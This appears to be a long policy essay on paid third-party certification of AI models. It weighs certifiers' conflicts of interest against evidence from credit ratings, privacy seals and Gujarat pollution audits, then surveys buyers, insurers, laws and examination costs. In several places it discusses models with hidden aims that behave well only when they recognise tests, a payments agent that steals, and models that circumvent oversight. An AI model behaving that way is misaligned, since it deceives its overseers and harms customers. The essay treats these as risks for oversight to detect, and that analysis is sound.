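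Sometimes the certifier finds a fault in its own test even though the model hasn't changed. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that the testing company Irregular traced several customers' incidents to one scenario whose supposedly isolated environment could reach the internet. The article suggests that every evaluation produce a receipt recording its configuration. If the payments agent's certifier later found that some scenarios had run without suppression, it could use the receipts to identify and repeat those runs. Without them, it would have to withdraw every certificate that the fault might have affected.

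Customers need to know in advance what will happen if an agent's certification lapses. A lapse does not show that the agent is dangerous, and switching off a payments system overnight could itself cause harm. The developer could keep the certified version available until the new one passes. If it cannot, the contract could reduce the agent's permissions until then, for instance by requiring a person to approve every payment above $500.

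## Whether a certifier paid by the developer will report bad news

A certifier with enough access may find that a model misbehaves. It then has to report this publicly, even though the model's developer often pays its fee and could hire another certifier next time. Economists have studied this conflict of interest in other markets for decades. They have found that certification can fail badly, and one field experiment found that changing auditors' incentives can improve it substantially.

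### Why a certificate may reveal little

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how good used cars can disappear from the market when sellers know about faults that buyers cannot see. The same reasoning applies to AI agents. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all agents are sound and worth $100,000 to a buyer, while the rest have a serious hidden flaw and are worth $20,000. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they offer the average, $60,000. If a sound agent costs $70,000 to build, its developer stops selling it. Buyers then realise that only flawed agents remain and offer $20,000. An honest certifier could revive the trade in sound agents, and their developers would gladly pay for the service.

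Buyers may still learn very little from a certifier that never lies. Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) considers a monopoly certifier that sees quality perfectly, but chooses its own fee and how much to disclose. Suppose agents are worth anything from $0 to $100,000, evenly spread, and compare two policies:

- The certifier publishes the exact value of each agent it examines. Its most profitable fee is $25,000, which only developers of the better half will pay. An agent worth exactly $50,000 earns its developer $25,000 either way, because uncertified agents sell for their own average of $25,000. The certifier collects an average of $12,500 per developer in the market.
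- The certifier gives every applicant the same certificate. Certified agents sell for the overall average, $50,000. If buyers assume that an agent without a certificate is worthless, every developer will pay up to $50,000 to avoid that verdict.

The certificate that gives buyers no information earns four times as much. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, because developers of the best agents will prefer a certifier that lets them stand out. That supports Hadfield and Clark's hope for competing private regulators. But Lizzeri assumes that certifiers follow the rules they publish, and a real one might alter a result to please a client.

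A developer that can hide failed assessments gains by shopping around even when every certifier is honest, because it needs only one lucky pass. In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp argued that this problem grows with the complexity of the product, because honest assessments then differ more and the most favourable one is further from the truth. The problem is serious for interpretability, since two competent examiners can reach different accounts of the same network.

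A dishonest certifier makes a simpler calculation. Suppose that reporting bad news would cost it $10 million in future fees, and that a false pass has a 10% chance of exposure. Honesty pays only if:

penalty × chance of exposure > fees lost through honesty

The penalty must therefore exceed $10 million ÷ 0.10, or $100 million. If the chance of exposure is 1%, as it might be for a hidden aim that the model rarely has a chance to act on, the penalty must exceed $1 billion. The penalty can include lost reputation and business as well as fines and damages. But a certifier worth $20 million cannot lose more than that, so the threat of ruin would deter it only if the chance of exposure were above 50%.

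### Privacy seals and credit ratings

In the 2000s, TRUSTe sold websites a seal meant to reassure visitors about privacy. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), Benjamin Edelman used independent safety tests to compare sites that had the seal with other sites. He rated 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the others, so relying on the seal would have made a visitor more likely to choose an untrustworthy site.

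The seal probably attracted dubious sites rather than making sites worse. TRUSTe's requirements were loose enough for many dubious sites to meet, and those sites had more to gain from a seal than sites people already trusted. Edelman did not find the same problem among sites certified by BBBOnLine, a rival scheme with stricter screening, even though its clients also paid for their seals. In 2014 TRUSTe settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised. It paid $200,000, less than $200 per missed check, which is a weak deterrent.

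Credit ratings offer a cleaner test of whether it matters who pays. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie studied the years around 1974, when Standard & Poor's began charging the companies that issue bonds instead of the investors who buy them. Before the switch, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's, which already charged issuers, to the same bonds. After it, the difference disappeared. The increase in Standard & Poor's ratings was concentrated among bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit, where the conflict of interest was greatest.

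More recent studies have found similar results. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarises a study by Griffin and Tang of one agency's ratings of complex debt securities. The agency's internal surveillance team judged the securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings from an agency paid by issuers with ratings from one paid by investors, and found that they differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

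The best-known figure comes from the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. House prices had collapsed in the meantime, and the agencies' models had badly underestimated how many borrowers could default together. An agency with no conflict of interest might have made the same mistake, so the figure is limited evidence that conflicts of interest distort ratings. It does show how widely an error can spread when thousands of certificates depend on one faulty method, which is also a risk for certificates based on interpretability.

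### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The experiment by Duflo and colleagues is the strongest evidence that changing auditors' incentives can change what they report. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and sent pollution readings to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors.

The scheme had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, could audit at most 15 plants a year, and had to stop auditing a plant after three years. The regulator could disqualify an auditor for false reports, but it thought the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants outside the reform paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a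 typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At those prices, auditors often invented some of their readings.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were eligible for these private audits. The researchers assigned 233 of them at random to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
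2. A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees. That covered the cost of an average audit and left a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. These colleges could not compete for the audits they were checking.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

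Near the end of the second year, the researchers also repeated readings at plants under the old system. The two groups looked very different:

| Measure | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of airborne particles that auditors placed just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings that fell in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

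The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but readings still clustered just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), so some auditors were probably still misreporting their results.

Replacing bad auditors with good ones does not seem to explain the improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and those firms reported higher pollution where the new rules applied than where the old ones did. So a certifier's good reputation with one client is weak evidence of how it will behave when another client has more power over it.

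About six months after the last audits, the reformed plants also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of less water pollution. The dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties, accounted for most of the reduction, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimated effect to about 0.11.

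Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed, but two results offer clues. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy, though the researchers did not randomise that change. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked became more accurate at plants under the old system too, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those readings as well.

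The parts also seem to depend on each other. Without checks, auditors could keep the higher pay without doing the work. Checks would be less effective if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win business. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work.

The plants had a reason to respond, because the regulator had real power over them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the electricity or water of almost 10% of the plants at least once. If nobody acts on a failed alignment certificate, honest certifiers may inform buyers without changing how developers behave.

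### Why electrical safety marks fared better

Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to test their products, yet people have trusted its mark for more than a century. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes the mark on a toaster as the kind of signal that AI lacks. The evidence for the laboratory's success is historical and much weaker than a randomised experiment, but several features of the system would make honesty more profitable.

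Faulty wiring causes shocks and fires, and investigators can often trace them to a particular product, so a false pass has a fair chance of being exposed. The laboratory tests products against published standards, which leaves less room for lenient interpretation, and a rival laboratory can repeat the test on another sample. The original laboratory also has thousands of clients, so losing one does it little harm. The fire insurers' early backing and OSHA's current supervision have also encouraged accurate results.

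Payment by the manufacturer does not by itself make a certificate unreliable. It does the most damage when the examiner depends heavily on a single client, has wide discretion, and makes errors that rarely come to light. A certifier of frontier models could face all three conditions at once.

### Goodfire, OpenAI and Anthropic

Interpretability certifiers would work in a small field where few people can check their work. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said that in every engagement she works with the client to define good performance, because clear standards do not exist yet. Working with the client may be the only way to design a useful test of a new product, but a certifier should not let the developer negotiate the pass mark.

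Assessors may also own the tools they use. Goodfire, for example, will analyse OpenAI's models with its own platform. If only Goodfire can run the platform, another team cannot repeat the analysis exactly, and Goodfire's mistakes will be harder to expose. A certifier could keep its tools proprietary but license them to anyone appointed to check its work.

Goodfire's relations with its clients show that much more than a fee can be at stake. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, published in November 2026, reported that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times that summer. At the time, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. According to a summary of the report by IT之家, a senior OpenAI executive suggested buying Goodfire or making another commercial arrangement.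 The two companies did not agree on a sale. Goodfire's managers reportedly thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers.

Goodfire had announced a valuation of $1.25 billion in February, so a $5 billion sale would have brought its owners about $3.75 billion more. If Goodfire were certifying an OpenAI model and a harsh report reduced the chance of such a sale by one percentage point, the report would cost the owners $37.5 million on average. If a false pass had a 10% chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to exceed $375 million for an honest report to leave the owners better off. This calculation is hypothetical. Goodfire is not acting as a certifier, and there is no evidence that the talks affected its findings.

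Anthropic also has a stake in Goodfire. It invested $1 million in 2025, which IT之家 describes as its first direct investment in another start-up. The sum is small for either company, but it creates a conflict of interest. Goodfire might go easy on Anthropic's models, or OpenAI might suspect it of being too hard on a shareholder's rival. Selling to several developers would make Goodfire less dependent on any one of them, but it would still depend on the industry it was judging.

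People also move between these companies. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Someone who has worked inside a developer knows where to look, but may also find it harder to deliver bad news to former colleagues or to a company that might offer them another job.

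Goodfire may not be an isolated case. Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal* relays a report that OpenAI was in talks to buy Trail of Bits, a well-known security auditing firm it had already worked with. If a developer acquires a certifier, its competitors can no longer use it as an independent examiner, and buyers may question the certificates it issued before the sale.

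METR has tried to avoid the payment problem by relying on donations. At least until 2025, its stated policy was to accept no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it did accept free access to models and computing credits. But METR still needs that access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside experts as testing its models by invitation, and an evaluator that publishes an embarrassing report might not be invited again. Donors can have preferences too, though they have less reason than a developer to want a particular model to pass.

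### What would make honesty pay

Brundage and colleagues recommend requiring disclosure of financial relationships and using standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. These rules would constrain some of the paper's contributors, who include staff of Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions.

An inexpensive first step would be a public register where developers had to enter every examination before it began, so that buyers could see which ones never led to a certificate. Paying certifiers in advance would also help, because they would have their money before the developer knew the result. The credit-rating agencies agreed to a similar arrangement with New York's attorney general in 2008. Even with both measures, certifiers would still hope for repeat business from the developer.

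Pooled fees and random assignment remove the conflict of interest that arises when a developer chooses and pays its own certifier. In the Gujarat experiment, however, research funds supplied the pool, so the experiment did not test whether an industry would accept a levy. Random assignment is also easier with dozens of audit firms than with the handful of teams that can examine a frontier model's internals. If there were only three such teams, and one had sold the developer consulting while another had taken its investment, only one would be eligible. The developer could also still reward a certifier afterwards by hiring its staff or buying the company.

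Re-examination increases the chance of exposure. A second team can examine an exact copy of an AI model, whereas pollution can change in the ten days between an audit and a repeat visit. But the measurements are still noisy. The payments agent's measured rise in misconduct had a standard error of about 0.53 percentage points, so two honest teams using separate sets of scenarios could differ by 1.5 points by chance.

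Repeating one examination would therefore expose a gross fabrication, but not a certifier that regularly lowered its results by half a point. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, an overseer would need to repeat about 18 examinations of this kind. If it repeated only 20% of them, as in Gujarat, the certifier would have issued about 90 certificates by then. A single certifier of frontier AI may never issue that many, so the overseer should repeat every examination, at least at first. Using the same scenarios for both teams would reduce the noise.

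Paying certifiers for agreeing with a second team of checkers, as the Gujarat scheme paid its auditors, would be risky. Gujarat's auditors and checkers measured the same pollutants with the same standard procedures, but interpretability examiners who use different methods can disagree in good faith. A certifier whose bonus depended on agreement could earn the most by predicting what the checkers would find and reporting that. Bonuses based on certifiers' performance in trials with planted flaws would be safer.

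Someone has to run these checks, and Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of US public companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Such powers are not enough on their own. Under Gujarat's old system, the regulator could disqualify dishonest auditors but had no routine way of identifying them. An overseer of interpretability certifiers would need its own staff and access to the models, or it would have to trust what the certifiers reported.

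Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between the industry and auditing, which would make it harder for a developer to influence auditors with job offers. These periods would not stop a developer from buying its certifier, so a separate rule could forbid it to invest in or acquire any firm that had certified its models in, say, the previous two years. Investors would then pay less for certification companies, and fewer people might start them. Limits on how long an auditor can serve one client are a weaker remedy. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, and auditors still falsified their reports.

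Liability increases the penalty for a false pass, but it can also deter honest certifiers. Fathom reports that it is almost entirely unsettled who would pay if a system passed an independent evaluation and later caused harm. Brown wants specialised insurance for assessors. Insurance would let a small certifier cover a large claim, but the certifier would have less to lose from a false pass unless its insurer monitored it closely or raised its premium afterwards.

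How fault is defined matters more than the size of the penalty. A test that catches 60% of hidden flaws misses 40% even when the certifier does everything right. If certifiers had to pay for every miss, they would charge very high fees, refuse to examine the most worrying models, or fail any model they had doubts about. A better rule would make them liable for departing from their published plan, for example by leaving out a failed run, skipping a control or overstating their method's detection rate. Signed records of each run would let a court establish these facts without deciding what the model's actual goal was.

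## Who would buy certification, and who could supply it

Business buyers, some insurers and several governments have begun to ask for independent checks on AI, but none is confirmed to have required evidence from a model's internals. Most accept a review of how the developer manages risk, or a test of what the product does.

### Buyers and the certificates on sale

The best-known AI certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold one, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), though some cover only parts of a company's AI work. The standard requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. The certificate gives worried corporate customers evidence that an outsider has checked these practices.

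In January 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI) became the first body that the UK's national accreditor approved to issue these certificates under its scheme. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three further services that BSI announced on 14 October. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that insures AI agents, also has a standard for them, called AIUC-1.

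| Product | What the examiner looks at | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages its AI risks | A management certificate |
| BSI biometric assessment | Technical documents, quality management and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and datasets | Preparation for EU approval, which BSI cannot yet grant |
| BSI performance assessment for language models | What a finished application, such as a chatbot, produces: correctness, relevance, toxicity | A report on strengths and weaknesses |
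| BSI risk management assessment | How well a company identifies and controls one product's risks | A certificate, a technical report and BSI's mark |
| AIUC-1 | A company's safeguards, and how its agent behaves under attack | A certificate that lasts a year, with new tests each quarter |

None of these assessments normally requires the examiner to look at a model's activations. An agent that behaved well only because it recognised tests could pass every assessment in the table that applied to it. But BSI's performance assessment has one advantage over the fictional certificate for the payments agent, because it covers the customer's own data, prompts and filters as well as the underlying model.

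BSI cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them. BSI sells that validation, and the answer doesn't show that leaders would pay for it. BSI also reports a finding that seems more informative, that only 28% of business leaders knew which data sources their companies had used to train or deploy their AI models. Sengupta and colleagues want buyers to use their contracts to ask which circuits produced a decision, but companies that don't know their data sources are unlikely to ask that.

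Buyers do have a financial reason to care. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability, except for intellectual property claims, to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the payments agent's developer used similar terms, and the agent stole $3 million from a customer that paid $200,000 a year, the customer could recover at most $200,000 from the developer under the contract.

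Customers who want certification have little bargaining power because there are only a few frontier developers to buy from. CSIS says large customers routinely report accepting terms from these developers that they would refuse from any other supplier. A customer that cannot negotiate a higher liability limit will probably not get its certifier access to the model's weights. Groups of buyers, or a government buying for many agencies, might have more success.

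### Insurers

Most insurers have so far responded to AI by securing the right not to cover it. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and by April state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests. The wording can be very broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Some insurers may never use these exclusions, and AIG has said it has no current plans to, but insurers that do exclude AI don't need evidence about anyone's model.

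A small group of specialists sells AI cover instead:

- Munich Re agrees a target accuracy or error rate with the customer, and pays if the system performs worse.
- Armilla covers underperformance, false outputs and regulatory violations, up to $25 million per customer.
- AIUC offers up to $50 million.
- Testudo covers lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI.

Munich Re's policy requires only measurements of the system's outputs. Underwriters at Beazley, another insurer, require customers to answer structured questions about how they govern their AI. None of the practices CSIS describes involves examining activations.

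Many insurers lack much more basic information. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market in 2025 and found that their answers mostly rested on opinion, partly because insurers often could not tell whether a customer was using AI. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers could not properly evaluate frontier models, because developers restricted access to some of them and public benchmarks no longer separated the best ones. Interpretability evidence could help insurers evaluate frontier models, but it would be premature for an insurer still trying to find out which model its customer runs.

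CSIS wants governments to license IVOs to fill the gap. It also discusses a sceptical study of cyber insurance by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff. They found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, while their security requirements stayed shallow. AI insurers could likewise make a profit without asking for a serious examination.

Demand for the insurance itself looks strong. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, surveyed 600 corporate insurance decision-makers. More than 90% wanted cover for AI threats, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But this survey again comes from the industry selling the insurance, and companies that want cover may not want the inspections.

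### Investors

Evidence about investors is thinner. Biometric Update writes that investors increasingly want independent evidence about AI products, but gives no figures. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, treat investors' due diligence as one of four market forces that could make AI safer, alongside insurance, auditing and procurement. They value an AI investment with a standard adjustment for risk:

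risk-adjusted value = expected return − (risk aversion × standard deviation of the return)

Suppose an investment has an expected return of $100 million and a standard deviation of $60 million, and the investor's risk aversion is 0.5. The risk-adjusted value is 100 − (0.5 × 60), or $70 million. If a certificate convinced the investor that the standard deviation was $50 million, the value would rise to $75 million, so the certificate would be worth up to $5 million.

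The expected return in this formula is the investor's own. Theft from outsiders who never sue would not reduce it, so investors have little reason to pay for a search that mainly protects other people. Moreira Tomei and colleagues list model interpretability among their targets for standardisation, but no investor is known to have required interpretability evidence as a condition of funding.

### What the laws require

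Laws could create steadier demand than any of these markets, but those passed so far mostly concern companies' procedures.

California enacted two laws on 9 September 2026. The first (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating certifiers as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Developers do not have to hire an IVO. Applicants must describe the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies they propose to use, so a certifier that relies on interpretability could apply. Developers may pay their IVO at market rates as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

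Early drafts gave developers a much stronger reason to volunteer. One would have made certification a defence against claims for injury or damage. A later one would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. In the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This change addresses much of Weil's objection to protecting certified developers from lawsuits, but it also removes most of the incentive that Fathom had suggested a state might offer.

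The second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires anyone who sells or conducts certain AI audits from January 2029 to register with the state. These are audits of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A suppression experiment would rarely count as such an audit, but some of the rules would suit an interpretability certifier well. Auditors must explain the basis for any claim that their methods are accurate, reliable or valid, and a certifier could report a detection rate there. Their reports must describe material gaps in the access they had. They may not audit a system they materially helped to develop for the client.

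The protections against conflicts of interest became weaker during drafting. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final version bars them only during the audit. Auditors give their reports to the client, and the state's public registry will list the auditors but not their findings.

Illinois's frontier AI law requires independent audits of developers' compliance, while California's and New York's do not, according to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028 if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor checks whether the developer has published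 a framework for managing catastrophic risks and followed it, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days.

The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, although the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The Act does not mention activations or interpretability, but it requires the framework to cover the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent oversight. If a developer's framework promised to test for this by suppressing the model's awareness of being tested, the auditor would have to check that the developer had done so. A developer that promised only behavioural tests could comply just as fully, so the developer largely decides whether interpretability matters to the audit.

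The Illinois independence rule is stricter than either California law in one respect, because it bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. Anthropic's $1 million investment in Goodfire would apparently disqualify Goodfire from auditing Anthropic while Anthropic held the stake.

The European Union's AI Act lets providers assess most listed high-risk uses themselves, including hiring and credit scoring, but some biometric systems need approval from an outside body. That body can get access to the trained model and its parameters only if it gives reasons and has found other reasonable ways of checking insufficient. This provision is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring evidence from inside a model, but it covers systems such as remote face identification, not general-purpose models suspected of hidden aims. The EU has postponed these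 rules to December 2027. Biometric Update reports that neither BSI nor its rival DEKRA has announced the official designation it would need to issue the approvals.

Of these texts, only the White House Accord on Super Intelligence explicitly calls for monitoring the alignment of frontier models, and it is voluntary. President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. As quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor "the capabilities and alignment" of their models and to have an external auditor or evaluator assess whether their controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. The outsider checks the monitoring, so a company could satisfy the accord without letting anyone else examine its models' internals.

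Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". The companies say they will meet regularly to agree on standards, so interpretability researchers could propose some.

### A mandate that produced 18 audit reports

Even a legal requirement may lead to few published audits. Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers may use automated tools for hiring and promotion only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Employers must also tell applicants about the tool.

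In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers, as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit the students could find.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer ignored the law or had no covered tool, a situation the researchers call null compliance. An employer with an embarrassing audit also has a reason to conclude that its tool falls outside the law. The 18 published reports may therefore make hiring tools in general look better than they are.

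Illinois's thresholds for revenue and computing power make it harder for developers to exclude themselves, and the attorney general will receive a copy of each redacted report. The White House Accord is more exposed to the New York problem because it has no list of required documents that outsiders could look for. If a company says nothing, its auditor could have found nothing, found something bad or never started work.

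### What an examination would cost

Many firms sell AI assurance in the broad sense. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the UK government estimated that 524 firms sold it in the United Kingdom, employing 12,572 people and adding about £1 billion to the economy. But only 84 of those firms specialised in it, and the estimate covers a wide range of products and services. It gives little indication of how many people could find a representation of test awareness in a frontier model and show that they had suppressed it.

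Apollo's pilot at OpenAI gives a rough idea of what such an examination might cost. Six people for four months is 24 person-months. At an assumed $30,000 per person-month, including salary and overheads, the labour would cost $720,000, excluding compute. That is between Brundage and colleagues' estimates for their two lowest levels of audit. Apollo's assignment is broader than a single alignment claim, so a narrow examination might be cheaper, but interpretability specialists might cost more. At $50,000 per person-month, the same work would cost $1.2 million.

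A certificate also needs a second team, which brings the labour cost back up to $1.44 million at the lower rate. Suppose that ten developers each release four model versions a year that need a full examination by two teams:

10 developers × 4 versions × 2 teams × 24 person-months = 1,920 person-months

That is 160 people working full-time, at a total cost of $57.6 million. Money is not the main obstacle, since each developer would pay about $5.8 million a year, or 1.2% of revenue for a developer that just met Illinois's $500 million threshold.

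Finding 160 suitable people would be much harder. That is about 27 teams the size of Apollo's at OpenAI or METR's at Anthropic, and most of those teams' work is not interpretability. No official count of interpretability specialists exists, but Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that they are scarce, and the developers are also competing to hire them. Automation could reduce the number needed, but people would still have to check the results, because AuditBench's AI investigator often misread the output of its interpretability tools.

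Funding currently favours companies that sell tools to developers. METR announced in 2024 that it had secured about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme. That would pay for the labour of 23 examinations, while the ten developers in the example would need 80 in a year. Goodfire raised $150 million from investors in February 2026, almost nine times METR's amount. Investors expect a return, and a company can sell far more by helping developers build better models than by examining models and occasionally telling developers to stop.

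Insurers could pay for examinations if the expected savings exceeded the cost. Suppose, as before, that a model has a 5% chance of a hidden aim and that a search finds half of such aims without false alarms. Suppose also that an undetected aim would cost the insurer the full limit of a policy. By refusing cover whenever the search found something, the insurer would save on average:

- $1.25 million on a $50 million policy, which is more than one team's $720,000 but less than the cost of two teams.
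- $625,000 on a $25 million policy, which would not pay for even one team.
- $250,000 on a $50 million policy if the search found only one hidden aim in ten.

The calculation probably overstates the value of certification, because a year-long policy is likely to outlast the model version the certifier examined. At the coverage limits offered in 2026, a single policy could seldom justify a thorough search. But thousands of customers may use the same model, so one examination could inform many policies. Each insurer would prefer a competitor to pay for it, but they could share the cost, as the fire insurers did when they backed Underwriters Laboratories.
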